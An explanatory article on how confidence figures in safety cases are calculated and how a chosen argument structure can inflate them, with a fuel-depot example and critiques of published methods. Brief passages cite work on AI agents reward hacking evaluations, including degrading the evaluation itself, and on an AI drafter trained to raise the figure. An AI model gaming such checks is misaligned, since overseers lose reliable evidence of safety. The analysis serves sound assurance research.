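# Confidence figures in safety cases as a target for optimisation

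## What a confidence figure says and how it can become a target

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, offshore oil installations, military equipment and cars, often because a regulator or customer wants to see one before the system goes into service. The wider term "assurance case" also covers arguments of the same form about security and other properties. A confidence figure is a single probability, such as 95%, that someone calculates from such an argument to express how strongly an assessor should believe its conclusion.

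Formal safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Dissatisfaction with rulebooks helped them spread. In the 1970s a British committee on workplace safety concluded that detailed rules encouraged people to comply without thinking, and that many rules were out of date by the time they took effect. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a review for NASA, traces the British safety case process to that finding. The operator now has to explain why its own system is safe, and the system is presumed unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) starts from the same presumption and proposes that developers of the most capable AI models adopt the practice.

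### A small example

Suppose a fuel depot has a storage tank with an automatic shut-off. A sensor watches the fuel level, a controller reads the sensor, and a valve stops the inflow when the tank is nearly full. The owner wants permission to fill the tank with nobody watching. An (invented) safety case for the shut-off could look like this:

| Part of the case | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
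| Top claim | The shut-off is acceptably safe for unattended filling of this tank | The three subclaims |
| Sensor subclaim | The sensor detects a nearly full tank | Bench tests of the sensor |
| Controller subclaim | The controller orders the valve to close whenever the sensor reports a nearly full tank | Software tests and a code review |
| Valve subclaim | The valve closes in time whenever the controller orders it to | 200 closing trials at the depot |
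| Sideclaim | The tank can overflow only if the sensor, the controller or the valve fails | A hazard analysis by the owner's engineers |

The top claim is the conclusion, and the subclaims are the statements that support it. Each subclaim here is also a leaf, a claim at the bottom of the argument. These leaves rest directly on evidence, but a leaf can also be a bare assumption. Real cases have many more layers. Graydon and Holloway mention arguments with perhaps thousands of reasoning steps and citations of evidence.

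The sideclaim states a condition that must hold for the subclaims to support the top claim. If the depot has an old bypass pipe that lets fuel into the tank around the valve, the tank can overflow even when all three subclaims are true. The bypass pipe is a defeater, a specific reason why a claim, an item of evidence or a step of the argument may be wrong. Another defeater would be that the bench tests used clean fuel, while the fuel at this depot leaves sludge on the sensor.

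Once assessors have dealt with the defeaters, they can ask whether the case is logically sound, meaning that every step follows and every premise has enough support to accept. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a method, Assurance 2.0, in which assessors calculate a probability only after establishing soundness.

### Confidence and doubt

Soundness is a yes-or-no judgement. Assessors use confidence to record differences of degree, such as good evidence for the valve and merely adequate evidence for the sensor. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) defines confidence in a claim as the assessor's subjective probability that the claim is true. Doubt is one minus confidence, so 90% confidence in the sensor subclaim leaves 10% doubt. A formula called a propagation rule then combines the numbers for the subclaims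 and the sideclaim into the confidence figure, which is the number for the top claim.

Confidence figures are subjective judgements, although assessors can and should base them on data where data exist. Two careful assessors can read the same 200 valve trials and reach figures of 97% and 90% without either making an arithmetical mistake.

Bloomfield and Rushby use the standard terms for two kinds of uncertainty an assessor faces. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world. Even a valve that engineers understand perfectly will jam now and then, and nobody can predict on which day. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what people know. For example, if the valve's closing trials took place in summer, it is unclear how well the results apply in January. A confidence figure mostly concerns epistemic uncertainty.

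The two are easy to mix up because a claim can itself contain a probability. The owner could replace "acceptably safe" with "fails less than once in 10,000 demands", where a demand is an occasion on which the tank gets nearly full and the shut-off has to act. An assessor might have 95% confidence in this claim about the equipment. The 95% is the assessor's probability that the claim is true, not the chance that the shut-off works on a given day. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare this to a weather forecaster who predicts sun all day and adds that confidence in the forecast is 95%, because such forecasts have been wrong one time in 20.

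The two numbers trade off against each other. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can make a very strong claim with lower confidence, or a weaker claim with higher confidence. The depot's owner could raise the confidence figure by changing "once in 10,000" to "once in 1,000", without changing the valve or the pipe. So a confidence figure means little without the exact wording of the claim next to it.

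Calculating the figure can still be useful. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed partly because the decision-makers understood "fair chance" differently. A number would have exposed the disagreement. In their opposite example, the Challenger disaster, engineers had serious qualitative worries about the shuttle's seals in the cold, but managers relied on quantitative risk estimates that left those worries out.

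### Goodhart's law

In July 1975, Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, gave a paper called "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" at a conference in Sydney. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, identifies the paper as the first appearance of what became Goodhart's law. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, calls the passage a "jocular footnote" and explains what prompted it.

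In 1970 the Bank of England published Goodhart's research on how much money people in Britain hold, given their incomes and the level of interest rates. The relationship looked stable, which suggested that the Bank could control the money supply through interest rates alone. The Bank used this as one argument for scrapping direct limits on bank lending, and the limits were removed in 1971. Within about two years the relationship had broken down for broad money, the measure the Bank preferred, though it held up for narrow money. Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to the reform, which left banks free to compete for deposits by offering much better interest rates. He also noticed that in most developed countries the relationship that failed worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred measure. He concluded in a footnote that a statistical regularity will collapse once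 a government relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later wrote the best-known version of this idea: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Nobody in this story cheated. The banks went about their business under new rules, and that was enough.

The American social scientist Donald Campbell (2011) made a related claim in an essay from 1976. He argued that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the number, and the more its use will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. In one of his cases, a school programme in Texarkana, private contractors earned more when pupils' test scores rose, and they taught the pupils the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought that test scores could be a good guide to achievement under ordinary teaching, but stopped being one when they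 became the goal. He fairly described his evidence as mostly anecdotal, though he gave many examples.

A recent theoretical paper on AI agents, *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), uses both names. In its "Goodhart regime", an agent shifts effort from what the evaluation misses to what it covers, without altering the evaluation. In its "Campbell regime", the agent is capable enough to degrade the evaluation itself. At the depot, an owner who pays for another 500 valve trials because they raise the figure, and never sends anyone to look for bypass pipes, is in the Goodhart regime. An owner who persuades the regulator to adopt a more generous formula is in the Campbell regime. The paper presents its results about the Campbell regime as conjectures.

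### Four uses that make the figure a target

A confidence figure that sits in an appendix and decides nothing gives people little reason to push on it. Four uses would change that.

The most obvious way a confidence figure can become a target is through a threshold, where the regulator approves the shut-off if the figure reaches, say, 95%. Graydon and Holloway examined twelve proposed methods for calculating confidence and found that the papers behind eight of them present the result as a way to judge whether a system is safe or secure enough to deploy. Most of these papers only imply a threshold, and few explain how high the figure would have to be or what else would count.

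A developer can also use the figure to decide when to stop safety work. Barrett and colleagues suggest this for lower-stakes systems, and it has obvious appeal in frontier AI, where no engineering standard yet specifies how much assurance is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby instead end work on an Assurance 2.0 case when the people involved are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. A numerical rule ends work once the figure reaches a threshold, regardless of which part of the argument raised it.

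Barrett and colleagues list the comparison of one argument with another among the benefits of having a figure, as do Bloomfield and Rushby. Suppose the depot's engineer writes two drafts from the same evidence, and one comes out at 91% and the other at 96%. The higher-scoring draft may make better use of the evidence, or it may make a more generous assumption somewhere, and the figure doesn't show which. An engineer who writes twenty drafts and submits the one with the highest figure will tend to pick drafts with generous assumptions, without meaning to.

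The last use is as a training signal for an AI system that drafts safety cases. Developers train language models partly by scoring their outputs and adjusting the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A confidence figure could serve as that score because software can calculate it. Researchers are already working on automatic review of assurance cases by language models, as in *LLMs as Judges* (2025). No published work appears to describe training a drafter on the confidence figure, so this use is an inference from how such models learn. Of the four uses, it would test the figure most severely, since training could try many thousands of drafts, while the depot's engineer tries twenty.

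### Why this figure is unusually exposed

Plenty of numbers serve as targets and remain useful. A confidence figure has two weaknesses that many of them lack.

The party that wants approval usually writes the argument. In the normal sequence Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer produces the case, someone else reviews it, and decision-makers use it to decide whether to go ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby add that assessors review the developer's case and do not build their own, although they may commission independent analyses. The developer therefore has more control over how it is judged than the contractors in Texarkana, who did not write their own test. The developer chooses the wording of the top claim, how to divide it into subclaims and which evidence to present, and often supplies the first estimate of how convincing that evidence is.

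This can happen without bad faith. Barrett and colleagues think blind spots are inevitable when AI developers assess their own systems, and they recommend outside challengers whose explicit job is to find flaws. Safety engineers have long used the term "paper safety" for what happens without real challenge. Feakins and colleagues explain it as a safety case that has become a bureaucratic exercise in confirming what everyone had already decided.

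Another weakness is that outcomes almost never correct the figure. The depot's owner, unlike a weather forecaster, does not find out each evening whether it was right. Suppose the tank's shut-off faces ten demands a year and fails either once in 10,000 demands, as claimed, or once in 1,000. Over ten years, or 100 demands, it has a 99% chance of a clean record at the claimed rate and a 90% chance at the worse one. An assessor who began with 90% confidence in the claimed rate should therefore have about 91% after a decade without an overflow.

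For more critical systems, relying on testing alone is impractical. A catastrophic failure in a commercial aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flying hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that demonstrating this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Engineers instead begin with well-founded confidence, from other evidence, that the design has few or no critical faults, and then add to that confidence through testing and early service. The safety record of airliners suggests that this works when people do it properly. But it also means that the assessment depends heavily on prior confidence where test data run out, and a good record for a whole industry is little evidence of whether a particular 95% confidence figure should have been 80%.

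Graydon and Holloway propose collecting many past safety cases and checking whether systems with higher confidence figures had fewer accidents. They say this is hard because accidents are rare and safety arguments are generally confidential.

### What evidence exists

As of late 2026, there seems to be no published study in which a developer or an AI model tried to raise a confidence figure while researchers tracked what happened to safety. Unpublished examples may well exist, given the confidentiality of safety cases. Researchers studying these figures have focused on other questions. Diemert and Weber (2026), for instance, model how much effort three of the methods take in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, because earlier work had found that the extra effort puts practitioners off using them. This may partly explain the lack of direct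 evidence, since few people have had reason to inflate a figure that is rarely calculated. AI drafters could remove much of that effort, so more people might calculate the figures and have reason to inflate them.

The case for concern therefore rests on three kinds of indirect evidence. The first is derivation, such as the sums for the tank, which can establish that a figure can rise while the system stays the same. The second is published counterexamples. Graydon and Holloway found inputs that produce an implausible result for nine of the twelve methods they examined, which proves that those methods can go wrong but not how often they would in practice. The third is evidence from other fields, such as Goodhart's work on banks and Campbell's on schools. The pressure and the distortion were both real in those cases, but a money supply or a test score differs from an argument that an expert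 is supposed to read.

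## How confidence is calculated from an argument

To calculate a confidence figure, Bloomfield and Rushby have the assessor give each leaf of the argument a probability and then apply a propagation rule at each step up to the top claim. Choosing the rule for each step is harder than the arithmetic, because the same three subclaims can yield 55% under one rule and 99.7% under another.

### From evidence to a leaf

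Evidence enters the argument in two stages. At the fuel depot, the valve trials first support a claim about what the engineers measured: the valve closed in time in all 200 trials. That claim then supports a more useful one, that the valve closes in time whenever the controller orders it to. The measured claim only reports what happened, so assessors normally treat it as certain. The leaf's confidence is then

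P(useful claim | measured claim),

where the bar means "given". An assessor who thinks that 200 clean trials make the useful claim 95% likely enters 95%.

Before using this number, assessors should check that the evidence distinguishes a good system from a bad one. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest comparing the probability of the evidence if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false. The 200 clean trials are weak evidence if a sticking valve would probably have passed them too. Evidence can fail this check even when the confidence number is high, as in a software example below.

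Leaves that don't rest on evidence need numbers too. The assessor or a subject expert estimates the probability that each assumption is true. A residual doubt is a known objection that the developers have accepted as too small to matter. The assessor can either leave it out or enter the probability that it will do no harm.

### The sideclaim and the adjustment factor

The simplest step above a leaf has one subclaim and one sideclaim. Its rule is

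confidence in the claim = k × confidence in the subclaim × confidence in the sideclaim.

The factor k is an optional adjustment for doubt about the inference itself. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the subclaim has 80% confidence, the inference has a factor of 0.95 and the sideclaim has 90% confidence, and multiplying them gives 68.4%. The factor is 1 unless the developer or assessor sets another value, and the method has no procedure for choosing that value.

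The assessor multiplies confidence in the subclaim by confidence in the sideclaim because the step needs both to hold. Strictly, the first figure should be confidence in the subclaim supposing that the sideclaim is true, but Bloomfield and Rushby expect this to make no difference in most cases. At the depot, for instance, a bypass pipe has no effect on whether the valve closes. If the assessor has 90% combined confidence in the depot's subclaims and 80% confidence that the hazard analysis missed nothing, confidence in the top claim is 72%.

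This product leaves something out. A tank with a bypass pipe might still never overflow, so the top claim can be true even when the sideclaim is false. Multiplying gives that possibility a probability of zero, which means that the 72% is really a floor (if the inputs are right). Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, write down an alternative in which a false sideclaim leaves the assessor at 50%, as a way of expressing complete ignorance:

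P(claim) = P(subclaims) × P(sideclaim) + 0.5 × (1 − P(sideclaim)).

For the depot this gives 82%, ten percentage points higher from the same judgements. Hafver and colleagues mention the formula only to warn against it, because they think such numbers look more precise than the assessor's knowledge justifies. They prefer to label claims true, false or uncertain, and to call a claim uncertain whenever nobody has established its sideclaim.

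### Rules for several subclaims

When a claim has several subclaims, the case is logically sound only if every one is true. Confidence, however, depends in Bloomfield and Rushby's approach on how much doubt about the claim the subclaims remove together. They define a concern as a scenario in which the claim is false, and they treat confidence as the share of concerns, weighted by probability, that the argument has eliminated. The right rule for calculating confidence from the subclaims therefore depends on whether they eliminate the same concerns or different ones.

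**Diverse legs.** Suppose a developer claims that some software contains no unreachable code, and supports this with both testing and static analysis (automatic inspection of the code without running it). These are two legs for the same claim. If their weaknesses are unrelated, the doubt that survives both is the product of the separate doubts:

doubt in the claim = doubt₁ × doubt₂ × … × doubtₙ.

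If testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis gives 90%, the doubts are 5% and 10%. Their product is 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. This calculation relies on the sideclaim that the two legs are diverse and independent. If the assessor has 90% confidence in the sideclaim, the result drops to just under 90%. Bloomfield and Rushby take this to show that diversity adds little when the sideclaim is weak, but in this example adding the second leg lowers confidence below the 95% from testing alone. This happens because the product rule for sideclaims counts no confidence from testing if the independence assumption fails.

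**Partitions.** Sometimes each subclaim covers a separate part of the problem, such as a different hazard or a different operating condition. The rule is then a weighted average,

confidence in the claim = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ,

where each weight w is the share of the total concern that lies in that part, and each c is confidence within that part only. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else, including both at once. Confidence in the three parts is 90%, 95% and 80%, so the average is 90.5%. With 99% confidence that the parts are separate and complete, the claim gets 89.6%.

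**Contained subclaims.** If one subclaim removes every concern that the others remove, the others add nothing, so the claim gets the highest confidence of any subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for such arguments in themselves, but keep the rule as a cautious fallback for argument legs whose independence nobody can justify.

**Chains.** In other arguments each subclaim depends on the one before, and the claim needs all of them. An example comes from the frontier AI safety case that Barrett and colleagues assessed. One of its claims was that a dangerous AI function would be out of service within a week. This required the developer to detect a novel cyber attack within a day, revise the safety case within five days of detection, and take the system offline within a day of the safety case's top claim becoming false. The assessors' confidence in these was 48%, 81% and 56%. The rule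 for a chain is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

which comes to about 21.8%. No independence assumption is needed, because the wording of the later subclaims already takes the success of the earlier ones for granted.

### One set of inputs, seven results

Bloomfield and Rushby apply all their rules to one example with three subclaims. The subclaims have confidence values c of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, so their doubts d are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. The results below are listed from lowest to highest and include those from two older rules, sum of doubts and product.

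| Rule | Formula | When it fits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃), or 0 if that is negative | The claim needs every subclaim, and their dependence is unknown | 0.55 |
| Product | c₁ × c₂ × c₃ | The claim needs every subclaim, and they are independent | 0.612 |
| Conditional chain | c₁ × P(c₂ given c₁) × P(c₃ given c₁ and c₂) | Each subclaim builds on the ones before | 0.761 |
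| Plain average | (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) ÷ 3 | Separate parts of equal weight | 0.85 |
| Weighted average | w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ | Separate parts of unequal weight | 0.865 |
| Maximum | Highest of c₁, c₂, c₃ | One subclaim covers all that the others cover | 0.90 |
| Product of doubts | 1 − d₁ × d₂ × d₃ | Diverse legs with independent doubts | 0.997 |

The rows are not seven estimates of the same quantity. The averages treat 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 as confidence within separate parts, while the other rules treat them as confidence in whole statements. The chain also needs information that the other rules don't use: the example supplies conditional values of 0.89 and 0.95, and these replace 0.85 and 0.80 in the calculation. (The weighted average of 0.865 uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in that order. The formula as printed swaps the last two weights, which would give 0.86.)

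The Fréchet bounds, named after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, help to sort out the spread. They are the lowest and highest results that the inputs allow, whatever the dependence between the subclaims. Imagine 100 equally likely scenarios. The first subclaim is false in 10 of them, the second in 15 and the third in 20. If these groups don't overlap at all, at least one subclaim is false in 45 scenarios, and all three are true in the other 55. If the groups overlap as much as possible, the group of 20 contains the other two, and all three subclaims are true in 80 scenarios. The probability that all the subclaims are true must therefore lie between 55% and 80%. In general,

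max(0, c₁ + … + cₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ min(c₁, …, cₙ).

The lower bound is the sum of doubts written another way.

With diverse legs, any one sound leg is enough to remove a concern, so what matters is the probability that at least one subclaim holds. That fails only in scenarios where all three are false together. There can be at most 10 of these, when the three groups overlap fully, and there may be none. The bounds are now 90% and 100%, or in general

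max(c₁, …, cₙ) ≤ P(at least one true) ≤ min(1, c₁ + … + cₙ).

Here the maximum rule gives the lower bound. The bounds can be much wider when the inputs are weak. If two legs each have 49% confidence, their combined confidence could be anywhere from 49% to 98%, and multiplying their doubts gives a confidence of 74%.

Confidence in the claim is 55–80% if it needs all three subclaims and 90–100% if it needs only one. These ranges do not overlap, so uncertainty about how the subclaims depend on each other explains only part of the spread. The choice between needing all the subclaims and needing only one makes the biggest difference, and more data about dependence won't settle it.

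The depot's top claim needs the sensor, the controller and the valve to work, so with these inputs confidence in it cannot exceed 80%, even before the sideclaim is counted. The 99.7% would suit a depot with three complete shut-offs, each able to stop the flow alone. Bloomfield and Rushby list the components of a larger system as a typical partition, so an assessor might make the less obvious mistake of averaging the figures for the sensor, controller and valve to get 85%. That would be justified only if each figure measured how much of that component's share of the concern the evidence had removed. If the figures are the probabilities that the three subclaims are true, 85% is impossible because it exceeds the 80% limit.

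### Why the older rules fell out of favour

Assurance 2.0 once had only two rules for calculating confidence, the product rule and the sum-of-doubts rule, so Barrett and colleagues used both. For the chain of detection, revision and removal, the sum-of-doubts rule gave a result of zero. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) described confidence calculations as mainly useful for less critical systems, where developers trade effort against confidence, and for judging residual doubts.

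Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use. One reason is that the results shrink at every level of the argument, so confidence in the top claim is always very low. The six published arguments that Diemert and Weber tabulate contain 110 items of evidence on average. With 99% confidence in each of 110 items, multiplying the confidences gives 33% and summing the doubts gives zero. The other reason is that the structure of the argument hardly affects the result. Multiplying the same confidences gives the same answer however the developer groups the evidence, so the calculation doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning between the evidence and the top claim.

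A low result can be correct. If a top claim needs 110 independent things to be true, and each has a 1% chance of being false, then 33% is the right figure. The better objection to the older rules is that they treat every subclaim as a separate requirement, when subclaims often play other roles, such as supporting each other. Bloomfield and Rushby still use the product for chains, where it is exact. They also suggest running both older rules as a supplement because, unlike the newer averages, these rules react sharply to a single weak subclaim.

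Barrett and colleagues cite another caution from Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier work, that the absolute values calculated for higher-level claims mean little and are useful only for comparison. A regulator who sets a 95% threshold relies on those absolute values.

### Bayesian networks

Some subclaims depend on each other in ways that none of these formulas can handle. For such steps, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, in which arrows link uncertain quantities. Each quantity has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities with arrows pointing to it.

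Their example is a claim that a piece of software is correct because it passed its tests. The network has four main quantities:

- The specification, which describes what the software should do, may be correct or incorrect. The assessor starts with 99% confidence that it is correct.
- The system is 99% likely to be correct if the specification is, and 50% likely if not.
- The test oracle, the means of deciding whether each test result is right, is 95% likely to be correct if the specification is, and 2% likely if not.
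- The test result depends on the system and the oracle. A correct system always passes with a correct oracle and passes half the time with a bad one. An incorrect system passes 5% of the time with a correct oracle and 30% with a bad one.

Engineers derive both the system and the oracle from the specification, so one mistake in the specification can put a fault into the system and also stop the oracle from catching it. The arrows represent this danger, which a simple formula would leave out.

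Before any tests, confidence that the system is correct is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.50, or 98.51%. Bloomfield and Rushby report that a correct system passes the tests 98.53% of the time and an incorrect one 33.07% of the time, and that passing raises confidence to 99.49%.

Confidence after a pass is high mainly because incorrect systems are rare to begin with. Out of 10,000 systems like this one, 149 would be incorrect, and about 49 of those would pass. About 9,706 correct systems would also pass, so only one in 200 of the systems that pass is incorrect. A pass therefore raises confidence from about 98.5% to about 99.5%. An assessor who started at 50% and used the same two pass rates would reach only 75% after a pass.

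Bloomfield and Rushby trace the weakness partly to the oracle, and add a check on the specification. Reviewers rate its testability, which is how likely tests derived from it are to reveal its mistakes, and testing goes ahead only if the rating is high. The assessor assumes that a correct specification gets a high rating 95% of the time and an incorrect one 20% of the time. A correct specification yields a correct oracle 99% of the time if its rating is high and 70% of the time if its rating is low.

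| Result reported by Bloomfield and Rushby | Without the check | With a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| An incorrect system passes | 33.07% | 13.33% |
| A correct system passes | 98.53% | 99.45% |
| The system is correct, given a pass | 99.49% | 99.85% |
| The system is correct, given a failure | 59.21% | 36.33% |

The check more than halves an incorrect system's chance of getting through, but raises confidence by only about a third of a percentage point. The gain is easier to see in the doubt, which falls from 0.51% to 0.15%. Someone who looked only at the confidence figure could easily conclude that the check was not worth doing.

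The published results do not quite follow from the published inputs. Recalculating the full network from the printed tables gives an incorrect system a 13.7% chance of passing without the check, with 99.79% confidence after a pass. With the check, the figures are 7.6% and 99.91%. The reported results all follow if an incorrect system with a bad oracle passes about 86% of the time instead of the printed 30%, so the 30% is probably a mistake. The example still works, because Bloomfield and Rushby say that they made up its numbers and that the relationships matter more than the values. But the discrepancy shows how little the confidence figure changes, since altering one input enough to more than double the pass rate of incorrect systems moved it by 0.3 percentage points.

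### Why software cannot read the network off the argument

An argument for the same software would list a correct specification, a correct oracle and passed tests side by side under the claim that the software is correct. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, these three have confidence of 99%, 92% and 97%, which they average to get 96%. Nothing in the diagram shows that a bad specification tends to produce a bad oracle. Someone who understands the project has to supply that knowledge, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby call building a network a creative act. They criticise an earlier method, by Denney, Pai and Habli, that generates the network automatically by drawing an arrow from each subclaim to its parent. The resulting network has the same shape as the argument, so it lacks the dependencies that were the reason for using a network.

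Other methods attach standard formulas to each step instead. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, use one called Noisy-OR for separate lines of support:

confidence = 1 − (1 − k) × (1 − v₁x₁) × … × (1 − vₙxₙ).

Here x is confidence in an item of evidence, v is how strongly that item would support the claim if it were sound, and k (the "leakage", unrelated to the adjustment factor above) is confidence in the claim from other sources. In their example, the assessor has 90% confidence in test results that would support the claim only weakly (v = 17%), and 50% confidence in an unreviewed mathematical proof that would support it fully (v = 100%). With no leakage, the formula gives about 58% confidence in the claim. If every v is 1 and k is 0, the formula becomes the product of doubts. A companion formula, Noisy-AND, covers claims that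 need all their subclaims, and it reduces to the ordinary product in the same way.

Hobbs and colleagues began studying hidden dependence after someone discovered that a piece of test equipment used for an already released safety case had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that had used it, across many branches of the argument, but the tree-shaped diagram could not show the connection. They therefore labelled the evidence in an example case for a train control system with the people and equipment behind it. One person had approved almost all of the verification reports, and doubting those approvals cut confidence in the top claim by 67.68%. Adding the labels by hand was tedious, but they expect that software could collect most of them from a company's existing records.

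### Dempster-Shafer methods

Six of the twelve methods that Graydon and Holloway reviewed use Dempster-Shafer theory or a related theory. These methods let an assessor separate "probably false" from "don't know", which a single probability cannot do. The assessor divides a total of 1 between belief that a claim is true, belief that it is false, and an uncommitted remainder, and rules then combine these amounts up the argument. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses subjective logic, which is closely related. In subjective logic, eight favourable observations and no unfavourable ones typically give 0.8 belief, no disbelief and 0.2 uncertainty, and more favourable observations would reduce the uncertainty. The extra detail takes work. For an argument of about 350 nodes, Diemert and Weber estimate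 26 hours for a Dempster-Shafer method and 14 for a Bayesian network built from standard formulas. Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods may suit the weighing of evidence but not the reasoning above it, and they take the many competing combination rules as a sign that nobody has settled how to apply the theory.

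## Choices of structure that raise the figure

Even under a fixed propagation rule, the drafter decides how many claims the argument contains, where to place each doubt and what to assert in the top claim. Each of these choices can raise the confidence figure without any change to the tank, the valve or the bypass pipe.

The best collection of examples comes from Graydon and Holloway, whose review of twelve methods also appeared in *Safety Science* in 2017. For each method, they first tried to reproduce the inventors' own worked example, then varied it to look for a result that no sensible engineer would accept. They kept the inventors' weights and formulas wherever they could, to avoid being accused of misusing the method. This worked for nine of the methods. Of the other three, two had no example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce, and one had an example they did not understand well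 enough to vary.

Graydon and Holloway were looking for implausible results, not cheating. The idea that a drafter could use the same variations to raise the figure is an inference, but the arithmetic is the same whatever the motive. The evidence that these choices raise the figure therefore consists of published counterexamples and simple derivations.

Graydon and Holloway accept that these methods may be generally accurate and go wrong only in corner cases, but they want to see studies of typical analysts assessing typical arguments. Even good results from such studies would offer little reassurance if approval depended on the figure, because a drafter who tries many versions of an argument and keeps the highest-scoring one will tend to select a corner case.

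### Splitting claims and redrawing hazards

Averages are the easiest results to raise. Suppose the depot's engineers have 95% confidence that the valve closes in time in warm weather, but only 50% confidence that it does in freezing weather, because they ran all their trials in summer. The plain average is 72.5%. The drafter then replaces the warm-weather claim with ten narrower ones, one for each temperature band, each at 95%. The average of the eleven claims is 90.9%, although nobody has learned anything about the valve in the cold. Bloomfield and Rushby use the same numbers to explain Graydon and Holloway's objection. Eight warm-weather claims would have been enough to reach 90%.

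The same thing can happen with hazards, because engineers have to decide where one hazard ends and the next begins. Graydon and Holloway tried a method that averages scores from −2 ("strongly unsatisfied") to 2 ("strongly satisfied"). Nine of the ten hazards in their example scored 2. For the tenth, the only evidence was the responsible engineer's opinion that the hazard probably wasn't under control, which scored −1. The claim that the system was safe still scored 1.85. When they described the nine well-controlled hazards as a single hazard, the score fell to 1.25, which is closer to plain "satisfied". Engineers could therefore raise the score by dividing the hazards that are under control into as many pieces as possible.

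They report a larger change for a method that calculates "sufficiency", the degree to which the evidence supports a claim. An argument over 21 hazards, with faulty evidence for one of them, had a sufficiency of 0.765. They say that merging 19 of the hazards into one cut this to 0.079 and made an acceptable argument unacceptable. The 0.079 looks like an arithmetic error. The three hazards left after the merger have sufficiencies of 0.8, 0.05 and 0.815, and dividing their total by the original 21 gives 0.079, while dividing it by three gives 0.555. A fall from 0.765 to 0.555 is still large for a change of labels, but the argument would probably remain acceptable, because the method's rough acceptance test compares sufficiency with uncertainty, which would be only about 0.075.

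Equal weights are part of the problem. Wherever the inventors gave weights for an argument over hazards, they made them equal, and they offered no other guidance. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's weighted average, splitting a claim does not change the figure if the drafter also splits its weight. If freezing weather accounts for half of the concern about the valve, it keeps that weight however many warm-weather claims there are, and the figure stays at 72.5%. But the drafter can still raise the figure by arguing for a different weight. If freezing weather is said to account for only a tenth of the concern, the figure is 90.5%, almost the same as from splitting the claim with equal weights.

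Bloomfield and Rushby instead call the example contrived, because a good argument divides along natural lines. If a drafter does split something, they expect confidence in each piece to fall. They illustrate this with a test campaign divided into ten parts, each of which supports less confidence than the whole.

The confidence figure for a claim depends on how much of the evidence the drafter assigns to it. For example, an assessor might start out treating every possible failure rate for a valve as equally likely. After 200 trials without a failure, this assessor has 87% confidence that the valve fails less than once in 100 demands. After only 20 such trials, the confidence is 19%.

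The reply covers divided evidence but not divided claims. If the valve closes in time in all warm weather, then it closes in time between 15 and 20 degrees, so a consistent assessor must have at least as much confidence in the narrow claim as in the broad one. The drafter can therefore enter 95% for all ten claims and cite the same design review under each without getting any single number wrong. When claims are divided, the protection has to come from the weights.

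### Surrounding a failure with good news

In six methods, Graydon and Holloway found that strong evidence for some claims could hide missing or contrary evidence. These are their results for five of the six:

| Type of method | What they changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster-Shafer, averaging over 21 hazards | The proof that one hazard is gone turns out to be faulty | 0.801 | 0.765 |
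| Same method and argument | Operating history shows one hazard occurring far too often | 0.801 | 0.777 |
| Subjective logic, airport X-ray machine | A software test fails, although a stronger proof now supports the software | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Dempster-Shafer, engine software | Confidence in one of four safety requirements drops from very high to very low | 0.988 | 0.973 |
| Weighted average, scale from −2 to 2 | An engineer thinks that one of ten hazards is probably not under control | 2.00 | 1.85 |
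| Bayesian network, airspeed probe | The probe fails more often than its limit allows | High | Medium |

The X-ray machine example shows how a drafter could raise the confidence figure through the choice of structure. The top claim, that engineers had eliminated all causes of excess radiation, had two supports, the software and a timer interlock. Graydon and Holloway supposed that a complete mathematical proof gave 95% belief in the software claim and that a failed test gave 95% disbelief. Together, these made belief and disbelief in the software claim both 49%. Belief in the top claim was still 90%, because the method combined the software and the interlock as alternatives.

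They then added a code inspection that found no problems and deserved only 60% belief. This raised belief in the software claim to 51%, against 47% disbelief, and belief in the top claim to 91%. But the test could have failed because a wrong compiler setting made the finished program unsafe, which inspecting the source code wouldn't reveal. The engineers should have found out why the test failed. A drafter who wants a higher figure has a reason to order another inspection instead, since investigating the failure might lower the figure.

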